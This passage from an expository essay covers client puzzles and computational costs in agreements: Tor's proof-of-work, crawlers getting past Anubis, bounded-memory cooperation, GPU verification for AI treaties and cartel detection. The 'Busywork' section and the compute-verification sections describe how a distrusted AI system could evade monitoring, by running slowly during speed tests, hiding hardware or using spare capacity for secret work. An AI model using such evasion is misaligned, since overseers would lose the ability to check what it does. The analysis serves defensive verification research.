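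Lee and colleagues also found that an attacker could manipulate the suggested amount of work. In one test, they raised it from zero to 27,636 with about $1.20 of computing, without filling the service's queue. They estimate that doing the same by ordinary flooding would have cost $479 an hour. The average wait on a fast desktop rose from around ten seconds to more than 30. On two slower devices, the average exceeded 90 seconds, so most attempts to connect failed.

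In this case, the attacker makes the service demand more work than honest users can do, so the puzzle itself keeps them out and the attacker doesn't have to outwork anyone. The condition *aW* > *g* doesn't cover this attack because it assumes that the attacker wants access and has to do the same work as everyone else. A poser that adjusts the required work automatically also has to make changing that requirement take a lot of work.

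Lee and colleagues argue that Tor's anonymity makes this difficult, because a service can't give each client quick, individual feedback on how much work to do. A service that reacts strongly to signs of congestion is easy to manipulate, but reacting weakly slows its response to a real flood. They propose an adjustable rule that makes manipulation require at least 80% as much work as ordinary flooding, though it weakens the response to temporary congestion.

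*Updating the Proof-of-Work Control Loop* (Aptekar-Cassels, April 2025) proposes a different rule for Tor. At the end of each period, the service counts the requests that did at least the suggested amount of work and compares them with the number it could have handled. If there were too many, it raises the suggested work. Otherwise it reduces the suggested work in proportion to its spare capacity. For example, if it could have handled 50,000 requests and only 10,000 did enough work, the suggested work falls to a fifth of its previous value. The rule also limits the suggested work to 10,000, the most that ordinary clients will attempt. Aptekar-Cassels argues that an attacker would then have to do the same total work whether it sent many low-effort requests or a few high-effort ones. Tor lists the proposal as open.

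### Phones and data centres

A phone takes longer than a server on each step of a fixed puzzle. It may also have to run the puzzle inside a browser, while the server can use a program written for its own processor. The phone's owner has to wait for the puzzle to finish, but a data centre can work on thousands of other tasks in the meantime. These differences raise *h* relative to *a*, which narrows the range of puzzle difficulties that work.

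Laurie and Clayton note that a puzzle taking ten seconds on a 3 GHz desktop could take an hour or more on a Palm Pilot, a pocket computer of the time. At that ratio, a puzzle the Palm Pilot could solve in a minute would take the desktop less than a fifth of a second.

*Memory-heavy* puzzles reduce this difference. Each step looks up a number in a table too large for the small, fast memory on the processor chip, and that number determines where to look next. The solver therefore waits for the main memory at every step, and a processor ten times as fast waits almost as long. Dwork, Goldberg and Naor designed a puzzle of this kind in *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam* (2003). A 3.06 GHz workstation solved it only about four times as fast as a television set-top box with a 233 MHz processor, although the workstation's clock was 13 times as fast.

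Even a fourfold difference in speed matters when the range of workable puzzle difficulties is narrow. A puzzle that limits the spammer's computer to 2,000 messages a day allows 33 times what Laurie and Clayton's average sender needs. If that sender's computer is four times as slow, their limit falls to about eight times what they need. Memory-heavy puzzles also don't reduce the advantage of having more machines. A data centre with 10,000 computers, each four times as fast as a phone, can solve 40,000 puzzles while the phone solves one.

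Tor's puzzle also requires memory, and it changes its hash function with every new seed, so a special-purpose chip would need much of the circuitry of an ordinary processor. This makes it hard for attackers to gain a large advantage by building special hardware. But the Tor Project says the puzzle tends to run 10 to 40 times slower on devices without a 64-bit processor, such as old phones. A user with such a phone may be unable to connect during an attack.

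### Anubis and the AI crawlers

Anubis brought client puzzles to the ordinary web in early 2025. Small websites use it to keep out *crawlers*, programs that download pages in bulk, often to collect text for training AI models. Anubis sits in front of the website and sends each new visitor's browser a hash puzzle. A browser that solves it gets a pass that typically lasts a week.

Anubis helped many sites at first. In a November mailing-list message, *More attacks by dump AI-bots*, Brucker (2025) reported that it was lowering the load on attacked servers "a lot". But he expected this to change, because the puzzles took little computation to solve and crawlers would learn to solve them once enough websites used Anubis.

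Brucker's explanation suggests that a fixed cost was keeping the crawlers away. Many crawlers simply download pages and don't run the programs in them, so they couldn't answer even an easy puzzle. Suppose it costs *F* to add a solver to a crawler, and *N* websites use Anubis. The crawler's owner gains

*N*(*g* − *c*) − *F*,

where *g* is now the value of a week's access to one site and *c* is the cost of one puzzle. If *F* is $10,000 and 100 sites use Anubis, each site has to be worth more than $100 for the work to pay off. With 11,500 sites, 87 cents each is enough. The more popular Anubis becomes, the less *F* protects each site, until only *c* is left.

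*c* is also tiny. At a common setting, the puzzle requires 16 zero bits and takes about 65,536 hashes to solve. Suppose a server core computes two million hashes a second and a phone's browser computes 100,000. Suppose also that the server core costs five cents an hour, roughly the price that Lee and colleagues used for their attacks. The table shows the effect of raising the difficulty.

| Zero bits | Phone | Server core | Cost of a million passes |
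|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.7 seconds | 0.03 seconds | $0.46 |
| 20 | 10 seconds | 0.5 seconds | $7.30 |
| 24 | 2.8 minutes | 8 seconds | $117 |

At the lowest setting, one core could earn a week's pass to 11,500 websites in a little over six minutes, for about half a cent. At the highest, phone users wait nearly three minutes and the crawler pays about a hundredth of a cent per website, so the puzzle would deter only a crawler that valued a week's access at less than that. No setting comes close to deterring a well-funded AI company while leaving the site usable on a phone. Memory-heavy puzzles wouldn't help much. Even if the phone were only four times as slow as the server core, a puzzle that kept a phone user waiting ten seconds would take the crawler 2.5 seconds of computing, or about $35 for a million passes.

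Jonathan Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN, hesitated to install a system like Anubis because he expected scraper operators to add code for solving the puzzles. The operators run their scrapers on other people's computers, he wrote, so they have little reason to care about using more processor time.

In August 2025, the code-hosting site Codeberg reported that AI crawlers had learned to solve Anubis's puzzles. The work of solving them didn't deter the crawlers. According to *Codeberg beset by AI bots that now bypass Anubis defense*, they slowed the site so much that the effect resembled a denial-of-service attack, and some came from networks belonging to the Chinese technology company Huawei. Codeberg stopped them by blocking their network addresses, which it had accidentally not done for the pages behind Anubis. An onion service couldn't have done this because it can't see its visitors'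 addresses.

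## Keeping an opponent too busy to cheat

The crawlers that slowed Codeberg could solve its puzzles and still download its pages because they had spare computing power. If they had been working at full capacity, they would have had to download fewer pages to solve the puzzles. A poser can use this effect to hold a solver to an agreement, by posing enough work to fill all the capacity that the agreement leaves free, so that the solver has none left for cheating. In the 1980s, game theorists found a version of this in which the scarce resource is memory.

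### Counting to the last round

Game theorists call an agreement that each side gains by breaking alone, like the one in the opening section, a *prisoner's dilemma*. Players cooperate by keeping the agreement and defect by breaking it. As before, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who cooperates alone gets 0. A player who defects alone now gets 4 instead of 5. Suppose two players know they will play exactly 100 rounds. In round 100 they have no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Nothing they do in round 99 can then affect round 100, so they defect in round 99 too. The same reasoning, called *backward induction*, applies to every earlier round, so each player ends up with 100 points instead of the 300 they would get by always cooperating. Real players often cooperate, but according to Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, every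 equilibrium of the game consists of constant defection.

In the argument, players can use any strategy, however complicated. A 100-round game has about 2^(2¹⁰⁰) strategies, a number with about 4 × 10²⁹ digits, and most would require enormous memory to carry out. Game theorists often represent a player with limited memory as a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states. Each state specifies a move, and the opponent's move determines the next state. For example, *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move, needs two states.

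*Rationality and Complexity*, a set of university slides, includes an exercise in which two tit-for-tat players play a game of four rounds. They cooperate throughout and get 12 points each. A player who defects before the last round gains one point but loses at least two in the next round, when the opponent retaliates. The only way to do better is to cooperate three times and defect in round 4, for 13 points. A finite-state machine needs four states to do this. Its opponent cooperates every time, so the machine can keep track of the round only by moving to a new state each time. If it returned to an earlier state, it would repeat the same loop and never defect. If neither player has more than three states, neither can improve on tit-for-tat, and they cooperate to the end.

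In the same way, players with at most 99 states can cooperate for 100 rounds. But a machine needs only seven bits of memory to have 100 states, so this limit would apply only to very simple players. The result also depends on the payoffs. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator were 5, a two-state machine that alternated between cooperating and defecting would score 13 against tit-for-tat in four rounds.

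### Business cards

Abraham Neyman showed in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) that cooperation is possible under much looser limits. For any whole number *k*, if the number of rounds *T* is large enough and both players have between *T*^(1/*k*) and *T*^*k* states, the game has an equilibrium in which the average payoff is within 1/*k* of the payoff from full cooperation. With *k* = 10 and a million rounds (assuming that is enough for the theorem to apply), the upper limit is 10⁶⁰ states, far more than a machine would need to count the rounds if it had nothing else to remember.

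The players can give each other something else to remember. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1994) proved a result of this kind in *On complexity as bounded rationality*. Yue and Mengrui outline the method in a class presentation about that paper, also titled *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality*. The players first exchange "business cards", strings that each must memorise. They then repeatedly cooperate for a while and prove that they still remember the cards. If either player deviates, the other defects for the rest of the game.

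A simplified version with 1,000 rounds might work like this:

1. Each player has a randomly chosen card of 12 moves, six of them defections, and plays it out in the first 12 rounds.
2. The players cooperate for 38 rounds.
3. They spend 12 rounds playing each other's cards back, then return to step 2.

The game ends after the twentieth stretch of cooperation, and each player averages about 2.76 points a round. All the cards contain the same number of defections, so no card is more profitable to send than another.

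A machine needs a separate loop of 50 states to store each of the 924 possible cards. That makes 46,200 states, plus about 2,500 for reading the card. Suppose the machine has no more than this. To defect in round 1,000 after receiving one particular card, it must replace that card's loop with a chain of 988 states, one for every remaining round. It can free the extra 938 states only by removing the loops for 19 other cards. The machine then gains one point if it receives the chosen card, but loses more than 1,600 if it receives any of those 19. Since all the cards are equally likely, counting to the last round lowers its expected score.

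Each extra bit of memory doubles the number of states and takes roughly one more round to fill, so a larger memory requires a longer card. The method therefore works only if the game has many more rounds than the player has bits of memory. According to Neyman's survey, constant defection is again the only outcome if the number of states grows exponentially with the number of rounds. A computer with 16 gigabytes of memory has 128 billion bits, so at one round a second the players would need about 4,000 years to exchange cards.

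### Whose memory has to be full?

Only one player needs a limited memory. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, a later paper by Neyman, shows that limiting one player's number of states to slower than exponential growth with the number of rounds is enough for cooperation. The other player can count the rounds and defect in the last one, but a player whose memory is full can't respond by defecting a round earlier, so cooperation doesn't unravel.

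This is awkward for a weak poser that wants to restrain a strong solver, because the limit can apply only to the poser. The theorem also doesn't guarantee an equal division. Constant defection is still an equilibrium, and in a long game so are outcomes where the weaker player gets close to 1.2 points a round and the stronger gets close to 3.6.

The stronger player can't easily use its memory to predict the weaker one. In *matching pennies*, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. Elchanan Ben-Porath, whose work Neyman describes, showed that in a long game a larger automaton gains almost nothing unless it has exponentially more states than the smaller one. A player with 40 bits of memory has about a trillion states, so an opponent would need on the order of a trillion bits of memory to beat it consistently.

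None of these results requires P ≠ NP. A player can read a card or play it back with hardly any computing, so the cards aren't hard problems. They take up memory because most random strings have no shorter description. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits but fewer than 2⁹⁰¹ descriptions of 900 bits or less, so a player who tries to save 100 bits will fail on almost every string, however good its algorithms are. Premise 2 therefore holds without any unproved assumption about algorithms when the resource being used up is memory instead of time.

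The poser must still know how much memory the other player has. In the 1,000-round example, a player with about 870,000 secret extra states could remember every card and also count the rounds. The arrangement is also sensitive to mistakes. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* criticises this approach for relying on patterns so complex that the machine needs all its power to follow them, which makes cooperation collapse when there is noise. If each player made a mistake once in a thousand moves, they would have about a 14% chance of finishing the example without one.

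Limits on program length have similar effects. *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines* describes Lacote's 2005 result that players can sustain cooperation in a finitely repeated game if and only if one player's strategy has a description much shorter than the number of rounds. For 1,000 rounds, that means well under 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of text. A game can also lower players' payoffs for using more memory instead of setting a fixed limit. *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (Hernández and Solan, 2014) shows that cooperation can then be an equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game if the players can randomise.

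### Busywork

A participant in an online discussion suggested a similar way of using up computing time when two AI systems distrust each other. One system could inspect the other's logs and confirm that it had run an agreed program, but couldn't tell from them whether it had also run something else. If the other system has computing power *A* and the agreed program needs *B*, the first could require it to also invert enough hashes to use up about *A* − *B*.

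Hash puzzles suit this purpose because even a weak poser can check them. Suppose *A* − *B* equals 10¹⁵ hashes a second, about the output of ten Bitcoin mining machines. If each puzzle requires 50 zero bits, an honest solver will return about 3,200 answers an hour, with a standard deviation of about 57. A solver that secretly diverts a tenth of its spare power will return about 320 fewer, a shortfall of more than five standard deviations. The poser can detect this by checking less than one hash a second, which a laptop can do.

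But the poser has to know both *A* and *B*, and the solver has good reason to mislead it. Another participant objected that the solver could deliberately run slowly when the poser tested its speed, or could find faster algorithms and ways to get more out of its hardware. Suppose the poser believes that *A* is 100 and *B* is 60, and demands 40 units of hashing. If the solver has 20 units of hidden hardware, can do the hashing with half the expected work, and can run the agreed program with 45 units, it has 55 units free, more than the 40 the poser was trying to use up. The solver could also do the hashing on specialised mining machines and keep its general-purpose computers for cheating.

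The same critic doubted that anyone would accept such a demand. If a medieval ruler had told a neighbouring country to enter every able-bodied person in a triathlon so that he could measure its strength, the critic argued, no sane leader would have agreed.

The proposer conceded that these tricks would complicate matters and suggested requiring standard hardware. He had been imagining unequal power, as when a feudal lord gives his vassals so much busywork that they have no time to plot. There, the stronger side makes the demand and can punish a vassal who refuses, but a vassal can't keep the lord busy in the same way. A weaker poser would need to control something the stronger side wants, or both sides would have to accept being checked in exchange for checking each other.

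### Filling chips and memory

Researchers who study international agreements on AI usually assume that both sides accept checks. Suppose two governments agree to stop training more powerful AI models but continue to use existing ones. Each needs to know that the other isn't secretly training models on its *GPUs*, the chips that run most large models. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) tests a form of cheating in which a hidden training program uses capacity left spare by the permitted work. Busywork could fill that capacity.

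Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tested whether puzzles can reveal what else a GPU is doing. They ran memory-heavy hash puzzles alongside a language model on a T4, an older data-centre chip. A model that used about 9 gigabytes of memory delayed the answers more than one that used 2 gigabytes. On the more powerful H100, they used puzzles that require multiplying matrices with 32,768 rows. This work occupies the circuits that AI models use most, and a solver can't easily pass it to a hash-mining machine. Larger models again caused longer delays.

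Solving times for these puzzles are random, so it takes a while to get a clear result. Even an average over 300 answers has a margin of error of about 6%, so a small hidden program could go unnoticed. Running the puzzles continuously also increased power consumption and slowed the permitted work.

Monfared and colleagues therefore also tried filling memory. They stored 60 gigabytes of random data on an H100 GPU and, at random intervals of up to two minutes, asked for a hash that depended on the data. Answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host computer's memory instead of the GPU's own. A model with 72 billion parameters was too large to fit beside the data, so running it pushed some of the data into the slower memory and detectably delayed the answers.

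The memory test used little extra power and barely slowed a permitted model that fitted in the remaining space. But it left only about 20 of an H100's roughly 80 gigabytes of memory free, and a hidden program that also fitted there could escape detection. Monfared and colleagues didn't set formal thresholds for suspicious delays or measure how often the tests would miss cheating or wrongly flag an honest operator.

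*Notes on software based compute usage verification* proposes filling 99% of a chip's memory to show that the chip is doing nothing else. The verifier sends 100 random bits, which the operator expands with a deliberately slow function into enough data to fill the memory. Sending all the data directly would take about 17 minutes for a 100-gigabyte chip, at the note's estimated speed of 0.1 gigabytes a second. The verifier then sends a stream of short challenges. Each one selects about half of the stored bits, and the operator must quickly answer whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. An operator that has thrown away much of the data can do little better than guess, and has about a one in a million chance of answering 20 challenges correctly.

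A weak verifier would have trouble checking these answers by recomputing them, because that takes the same long calculation. The author suggests asking the operator for a short proof instead. The operator could still cheat by keeping some of the data on a disk or using another processor to answer. The author also hadn't checked whether the method works on an H100. A version that lets the chip run an agreed program relies on obfuscation, which is far too slow in practice. The author warns that the note may contain major errors, and prefers the simpler solution of having American and Chinese technicians set up the chips together in a data centre in Greenland.

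The engineering company Amodo Design has tested memory filling on real machines. The aim is to periodically erase everything on them, since a secret training program can't continue if it loses the model it is training. In the company's *Memory Wipes*, the machine fills its memory with hashes, each calculated from earlier ones, and the verifier asks for a few at random. A cheater that had discarded one of these would have to compute at least 65,536 others to recover it. The tested processor could compute about 40,900 in the millisecond allowed for an answer, so a cheater would need a processor only 1.6 times as fast. But the company expects real connections to take much less than a millisecond, which would allow a stricter deadline.

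To fill 130 gibibytes of memory, the machine would have to compute about 2,000 times as many hashes as it keeps, which would take around 61 hours. The extra hashes serve only to make the final ones hard to recover. Dividing the memory into smaller pieces makes this much faster. Based on tests with H200 chips, Amodo Design estimates that one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes, or about 3% of the day if the operator does it daily. But filling the tray's disks as well could take over 24 hours, because Amodo's test drive slowed to about 160 mebibytes a second.

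The verifier must also check that the machine isn't borrowing another machine's memory. Cankaya estimates in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that a server can read its own memory in 70 to 200 nanoseconds but needs one or two microseconds to fetch data from another server. This difference should be measurable, but Cankaya knows of no one who has demonstrated it with challenges sent over a network. He treats memory challenges as an optional addition to devices that record network traffic. The checks don't have to catch every violation, because a government that wants to cheat secretly will be deterred if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain. If the penalty is 20 times the gain, a detection rate above 5% is enough.

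### Accounting for spare capacity

Other proposals try to account for a data centre's capacity without filling it with hash puzzles, so the chips can do work that is useful to the operator. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes *compute accounting*, in which the operator declares what work its chips have done and the verifier reruns parts of it to check. If the verified work adds up to nearly everything the chips could have done, they had too little capacity left for a large secret training run.

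*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests estimating a cluster's total computation from sensors such as power meters. This is one of the paper's six approaches, which also include security features in chips and programmes for whistleblowers. The paper warns that operators will probably be able to get around the technical approaches until researchers make substantial progress. One open problem is estimating how efficiently a particular cluster could do its declared work, because an operator that has secretly found a better method can declare the usual amount of work and use the spare computation for something else.

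Electrical measurements can also help identify the work being done. According to *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Gargiulo and Kulp trained a program to recognise AI training from the current a GPU draws. It was 97% accurate on families of models it hadn't seen. But such a detector learns only the forms of cheating that the verifier anticipated. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that processors issue a receipt for each job, but leaves open how to stop an operator from bringing in the results of undeclared computing disguised as training data.

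Even honest operators may declare less work than their chips do, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of an operator that declares 10²⁵ operations when its chips have performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. If the verifier accepts without checking that repeated calculations explain the difference, a dishonest operator could use a third of its chips' work for something else.

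## When hard problems help agreements and when they undermine them

An agreement between rivals lasts only if each side can detect and punish cheating. Both tasks can take a lot of computing, so a hard problem can weaken or strengthen an agreement, depending on who has to solve it.

### The folk theorem

Players with unlimited memory defect throughout a prisoner's dilemma that has a known last round, but they can cooperate if the game goes on forever. Suppose each round again pays 3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 4 for defecting alone, and both players cooperate until one defects, after which both defect forever. If each round's payoff is worth a fraction β of the previous round's, a player who always cooperates gets 3/(1 − β) in total, and one who defects at once gets 4 + β/(1 − β). Cooperating is at least as good when β is at least 1/3, so even very impatient players can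 keep the agreement.

The *folk theorem* extends this idea to other games. A player's *minmax payoff* is the lowest average payoff that the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. In this prisoner's dilemma it is 1. According to the theorem, if a schedule of moves gives every player an average above their minmax payoff, sufficiently patient players have an equilibrium in which they follow that schedule and, if anyone deviates, hold that player to their minmax payoff.

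The schedule doesn't have to be fair. If one player defects in every second round while the other always cooperates, the first averages 3.5 and the second 1.5, both still more than 1. A poser that relies on the folk theorem also has to be able to hurt the solver. If the solver does almost as well after the agreement collapses, the threat of collapse won't restrain it much.

### Punishments that are hard to find

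In a two-player game, the punisher can work out the harshest punishment in polynomial time with linear programming, a method for finding the best choice under a set of constraints. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues showed in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2007) that this becomes hard with three players, because two punishers have to combine their moves.

Their proof uses the NP-complete problem of colouring the points of a network with three colours so that linked points have different colours. Two punishers each name a point and a colour. The third player picks one of the punishers and guesses which point that punisher named. The third player wins 1 for a correct guess, and also wins 1 if the punishers give one point two colours or two linked points the same colour.

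Suppose the network has ten points. If a valid colouring exists, the punishers can each pick a point at random and name its colour. They never contradict each other, and the third player wins only 10% of the time. If no valid colouring exists, the third player can win at least 10.33% of the time. If either punisher names some point at least that often, the third player can guess that point. Otherwise, both punishers spread their choices so evenly that they contradict each other at least 0.44% of the time, and the third player can guess at random and also win when they contradict each other. An algorithm that computed the minmax payoff accurately would therefore reveal whether the network has a valid colouring.

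A third of a percentage point would hardly matter to a real alliance, and players can reach an equilibrium without using the harshest punishment. So Borgs and colleagues also proved a result that covers every kind of equilibrium. They take a two-player game and add a *kibitzer*, an onlooker who criticises the players' moves. In each round, the kibitzer names one player and an alternative move. The player pays the kibitzer the difference if the alternative would have earned that player more, and receives the difference from the kibitzer if it would have earned less. There are no other payments.

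Suppose the original game is matching pennies for $1, and the player who wants the coins to match shows heads 60% of the time. The other player tosses a fair coin and breaks even, but would make an average of 20 cents a round by always showing tails. The kibitzer suggests tails every time and collects the 20 cents. The kibitzer can make money this way unless each player is already responding as well as possible to the other, which means they are playing an equilibrium of the original game. All three can guarantee themselves an average of at least zero, and the payments sum to zero, so nobody makes or loses money in an equilibrium of the repeated game. The two players must therefore play an equilibrium of the original game in every round.

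A fast algorithm for finding equilibria of three-player repeated games would thus find equilibria of two-player games that are played only once. Theorists know of no fast algorithm for these two-player games and consider one unlikely, but they don't base this view on P ≠ NP. Every such game has an equilibrium, and finding one is a problem in PPAD, a class of problems that always have solutions. Nobody knows how to derive the hardness of PPAD from P ≠ NP.

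If PPAD is hard, no fast method can find an equilibrium of every repeated game. This is less discouraging for actual agreements than it sounds. The kibitzer's payments only transfer money among the three players, so they have nothing to gain from cooperating. Borgs and colleagues can modify the game so that the players have something to lose, but only a small amount. In a prisoner's dilemma with many players, everyone can punish a cheat just by defecting, which requires no computation.

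### Sharing a secret in public

In *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, Halpern, Pass and Lior Seeman avoid the difficulty by changing two assumptions. Borgs and colleagues let a deviating player use any strategy, however hard to compute, and their players remember only the public history of moves. Halpern, Pass and Seeman limit everyone, including deviators, to polynomial-time programs that can keep secrets in memory. If public-key encryption is possible, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, an algorithm can then find an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time for any fixed number of sufficiently patient players.

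Secrets help because they let punishers coordinate. Suppose a deviator picks heads or tails and gets $1 unless both punishers pick the other face. If the punishers toss separate coins, they succeed a quarter of the time, and the deviator averages 75 cents. If they follow a single toss that the deviator can't see, they succeed half the time, and the deviator averages 50 cents. When punishers can coordinate like this, linear programming finds the harshest punishment even with three or more players.

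The players have no private channel, since everyone sees every move, so they share the secret in the moves themselves:

1. The players follow an agreed schedule until somebody deviates.
2. Each punisher creates a public key and a matching private key, then spells out the public key in moves, for example by treating "cooperate" as 0 and "defect" as 1.
3. One punisher picks a random string, encrypts it with the others' public keys, and spells out the results in the same way.
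4. The punishers decrypt the string and use it to generate the same sequence of random-looking moves, with which they punish the deviator from then on.

The deviator sees all of this but can't predict the punishers' moves without breaking the encryption. The punishers have in effect posed a hard problem to an opponent who may have far more computing power than they do. A deviator with a secret shortcut could recover the string and avoid much of the punishment.

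The exchange also takes time. With three players and 2,048-bit keys, the punishers need about 4,096 rounds, or 11 years at one round a day, to spell out their keys and one encrypted string. The deviator may profit until they finish. If it gains 1 in each of those rounds and loses 1 in every later round, the threat works only if players discount each round by less than about 0.017%.

Like Bob's threat in the factoring game, this punishment may not be credible, since it can also hurt the punishers. Halpern, Pass and Seeman therefore give a second version, in which everyone returns to the schedule after a limited punishment. Players create new keys for each punishment because, for any public key, some fast program already contains the matching private key, even if nobody can find that program efficiently. Using each key only briefly limits what a deviator could gain from such a program.

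If P = NP and the algorithm for solving NP problems is practical, this encryption fails, but the players no longer need it. They could compute an equilibrium directly, since they can quickly check whether a proposed set of moves is close to one.

### Detecting secret price cuts

Players can't punish cheating they don't notice. In 1964 the economist George Stigler identified this as the main difficulty for firms that agree to keep prices high, because each can gain by secretly undercutting the others. *Markets are competitive if and only if P ≠ NP* (Maymin, 2026) turns Stigler's difficulty into a computational problem.

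In Maymin's model, demand depends on a hidden state and random noise. If 100 separate yes-or-no influences make up the state, it has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values. After each period, every firm sees all prices and quantities sold. The firms then have to decide whether there is a witness that nobody cheated, which is a demand state that could explain what they see if everyone had kept the agreement.

Maymin argues that if P = NP, firms can quickly find the most profitable joint prices, detect cheating and work out punishments, so the folk theorem makes collusion an equilibrium for patient firms. If P ≠ NP, Maymin also needs to assume that no fast algorithm can solve the detection problem noticeably more than half the time on the data the market produces. Firms can then cut prices without fear of punishment, and competition returns.

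To prove that detection is NP-hard, Maymin turns a SAT formula into a market with one firm for each clause. The hidden demand state assigns true or false to each variable, and a firm sells one extra unit when the assignment satisfies its clause. The firms have all agreed to charge the same price whatever the state. When every firm sells its extra unit, a demand state can explain the sales only if the formula has a solution.

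Maymin has shown that a question about the sales figures is hard, but the firms in this model don't have to answer it to catch a rival undercutting the agreed price, because they can see each other's prices. Sales also don't depend on prices, so a firm would gain nothing by undercutting.

In a more natural agreement, prices would follow demand, so a firm could cut its price and blame weak demand. The model doesn't specify how firms could match their prices to a state that none of them observes. Maymin gives an example with two firms whose costs are 1 per unit. On average, each sells *a* − *p* + *p*′/2 units, where *p* is its own price, *p*′ is its rival's, and *a* is 10 when demand is high and 4 when it is low. The most profitable joint prices are 10.5 and 4.5, although Maymin gives them as 7 and 4. When demand is high, a cheat would do best by charging about 8.1, but that is neither of the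 agreed prices, so the other firm would notice. If the cheat charged 4.5 and pretended demand was low, it would earn 37.6, less than the 45.1 it would earn by keeping the agreement.

With many demand levels, the agreed prices lie closer together, so a cheating firm can charge the slightly lower price agreed for slightly weaker demand and blame demand for the cut. If noise hides the true level of demand, its rivals can't refute this excuse, because they lack information that a faster algorithm can't supply. Maymin's proof that profitable cheating can go undetected assumes a lot of noise, so P = NP might not help the cartel detect it.

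### How strong is the second condition?

Maymin's statement of the condition is incomplete because it doesn't specify how often firms cheat. When every firm keeps the agreement, the true demand state always explains the data, so a program that always answers "nobody cheated" is right every time. The condition can hold only if the data are about equally likely to come from cheating and from compliance.

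Even with that repaired, the condition requires a strong form of average-case hardness. Maymin concedes that it is "strictly stronger than P ≠ NP" but argues that it holds for almost all demand functions, because detection is easy only when demand has some special structure. NP-hardness doesn't imply this, as the failure of the knapsack cryptosystem showed. Maymin conjectures that three kinds of structure cover all the easy cases. Real markets may well have one of them, sparsity, since many products compete closely with only a few others.

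The title is also too strong, because the argument needs this condition and not just P ≠ NP. The condition implies P ≠ NP, but if P ≠ NP and typical markets still produce easy detection problems, firms can collude.

Firms also don't need perfect detection. Maymin argues that patient firms whose detection method is right 60% of the time can secure at least 60% of the full collusive profit. This guarantee is sometimes weak, because the two firms in the example above would earn 89% of the collusive profit just by competing. Firms can also avoid the detection problem by using simple rules, such as matching the market leader's price.

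Maymin expects AI to make collusion more common by making cheating easier to detect, and cites a finding by Stephanie Assad and colleagues that pricing software raised margins at German petrol stations by 9%. Drivers and rivals can read a petrol station's prices from the road, so this is evidence that software can help firms keep prices high, but not that an NP-hard problem had been stopping them. Maymin's warning that published market data can help cartels is more convincing, and it doesn't depend on P versus NP. Parties that want to keep an agreement should make each other's conduct easy to observe, whereas a regulator that wants to break up a cartel may prefer to make it harder for the members to observe each other.

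### Can traders search every strategy?

An earlier companion paper, *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP* (Maymin, 2009), made a similar argument about financial markets. A market is *weak-form efficient* if traders can't use past prices to predict future ones. Maymin argues that profitable patterns survive when traders can't search through all possible strategies.

The search can be easy even when there are many strategies. For a single asset, Maymin gives a fast method that collects every occurrence of each pattern of rises and falls, then buys after the patterns that usually preceded a rise. The problem becomes NP-complete when traders choose among several assets with a limited budget, because they then face a knapsack problem, in which they must find a set of purchases that costs no more than the budget and earns at least a target profit.

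Knapsack problems are hard only when the numbers in them have very many digits. A textbook method takes about as many steps as the number of items times the budget. With 1,000 possible purchases and a budget of $1 million, counted in cents, it takes about 10¹¹ steps, which a computer doing a billion steps a second finishes in less than two minutes. Traders can also remove most of the profit from a pattern without finding the best set of purchases.

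To argue the converse, Maymin proposes using an efficient market to solve SAT. Each variable becomes a security, and each clause becomes a combined order. For example, (*a* or *b* or not *c*) becomes an order to buy A, buy B or sell C, in which filling one part cancels the others. Maymin argues that if some way of filling all the orders guarantees a profit, traders in an efficient market should find it. But Maymin doesn't explain what would stop traders from filling one order to buy A and another to sell A, which would make the same variable both true and false. Efficiency in the usual sense also doesn't require traders to find every profit hidden in a set of orders.

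Maymin's evidence comes from a strategy of buying shares that have recently done well and selling those that have done badly. It lost 6.56% on average in 1927–1940, then gained 3.65% in 1941–1965 and 5.10% in 1965–1989. Over those years, the main database of share prices grew from 125,000 entries to about 1.75 million. Maymin had predicted that more data would leave more patterns undiscovered, but three periods are too few to separate the effect of the data from everything else that changed. The 2026 paper combines the two arguments to conclude that markets can't be both efficient and competitive, but this conclusion depends on both equivalences, and neither looks secure.

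### Paying for answers

A weak agent can also get a strong solver to cooperate by buying answers from it. If a buyer values the factors of a number at $100 and a solver can find them with $40 of computing, any price in between benefits both. The buyer can check the factors before paying. If the solver worries that the buyer will take the factors without paying, a third party can hold the payment and check the factors. Checking takes so little computing that almost anyone could be the third party.

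Other answers have no short witness. Suppose the buyer wants to know how many assignments satisfy a formula. The solver could list them all, but the buyer might not have time to read the list and couldn't easily tell whether it was complete. *Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) shows how the buyer can set payments so that the solver earns the most by giving the correct number, even if the buyer never checks it.

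The buyer can pay the solver using a *scoring rule*, a payment rule under which forecasters earn the most on average by reporting their true beliefs. The solver reports the number of satisfying assignments, and the buyer divides it by the total number of assignments to get a share *q*. The buyer then tests one assignment chosen at random. If it satisfies the formula, the buyer pays 2 − 2(1 − *q*)² dollars. If not, the buyer pays 2 − 2*q*² dollars. A higher *q* therefore earns the solver more if the random assignment satisfies the formula and less if it doesn't.

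The three-variable, four-clause formula from the opening section has one solution among eight assignments, so the true share is 1/8. The table shows what the solver earns for several answers.

| Reported number | Pay if the assignment works | Pay if it fails | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.00 | $2.00 | $1.750 |
| 1 | $0.47 | $1.97 | $1.781 |
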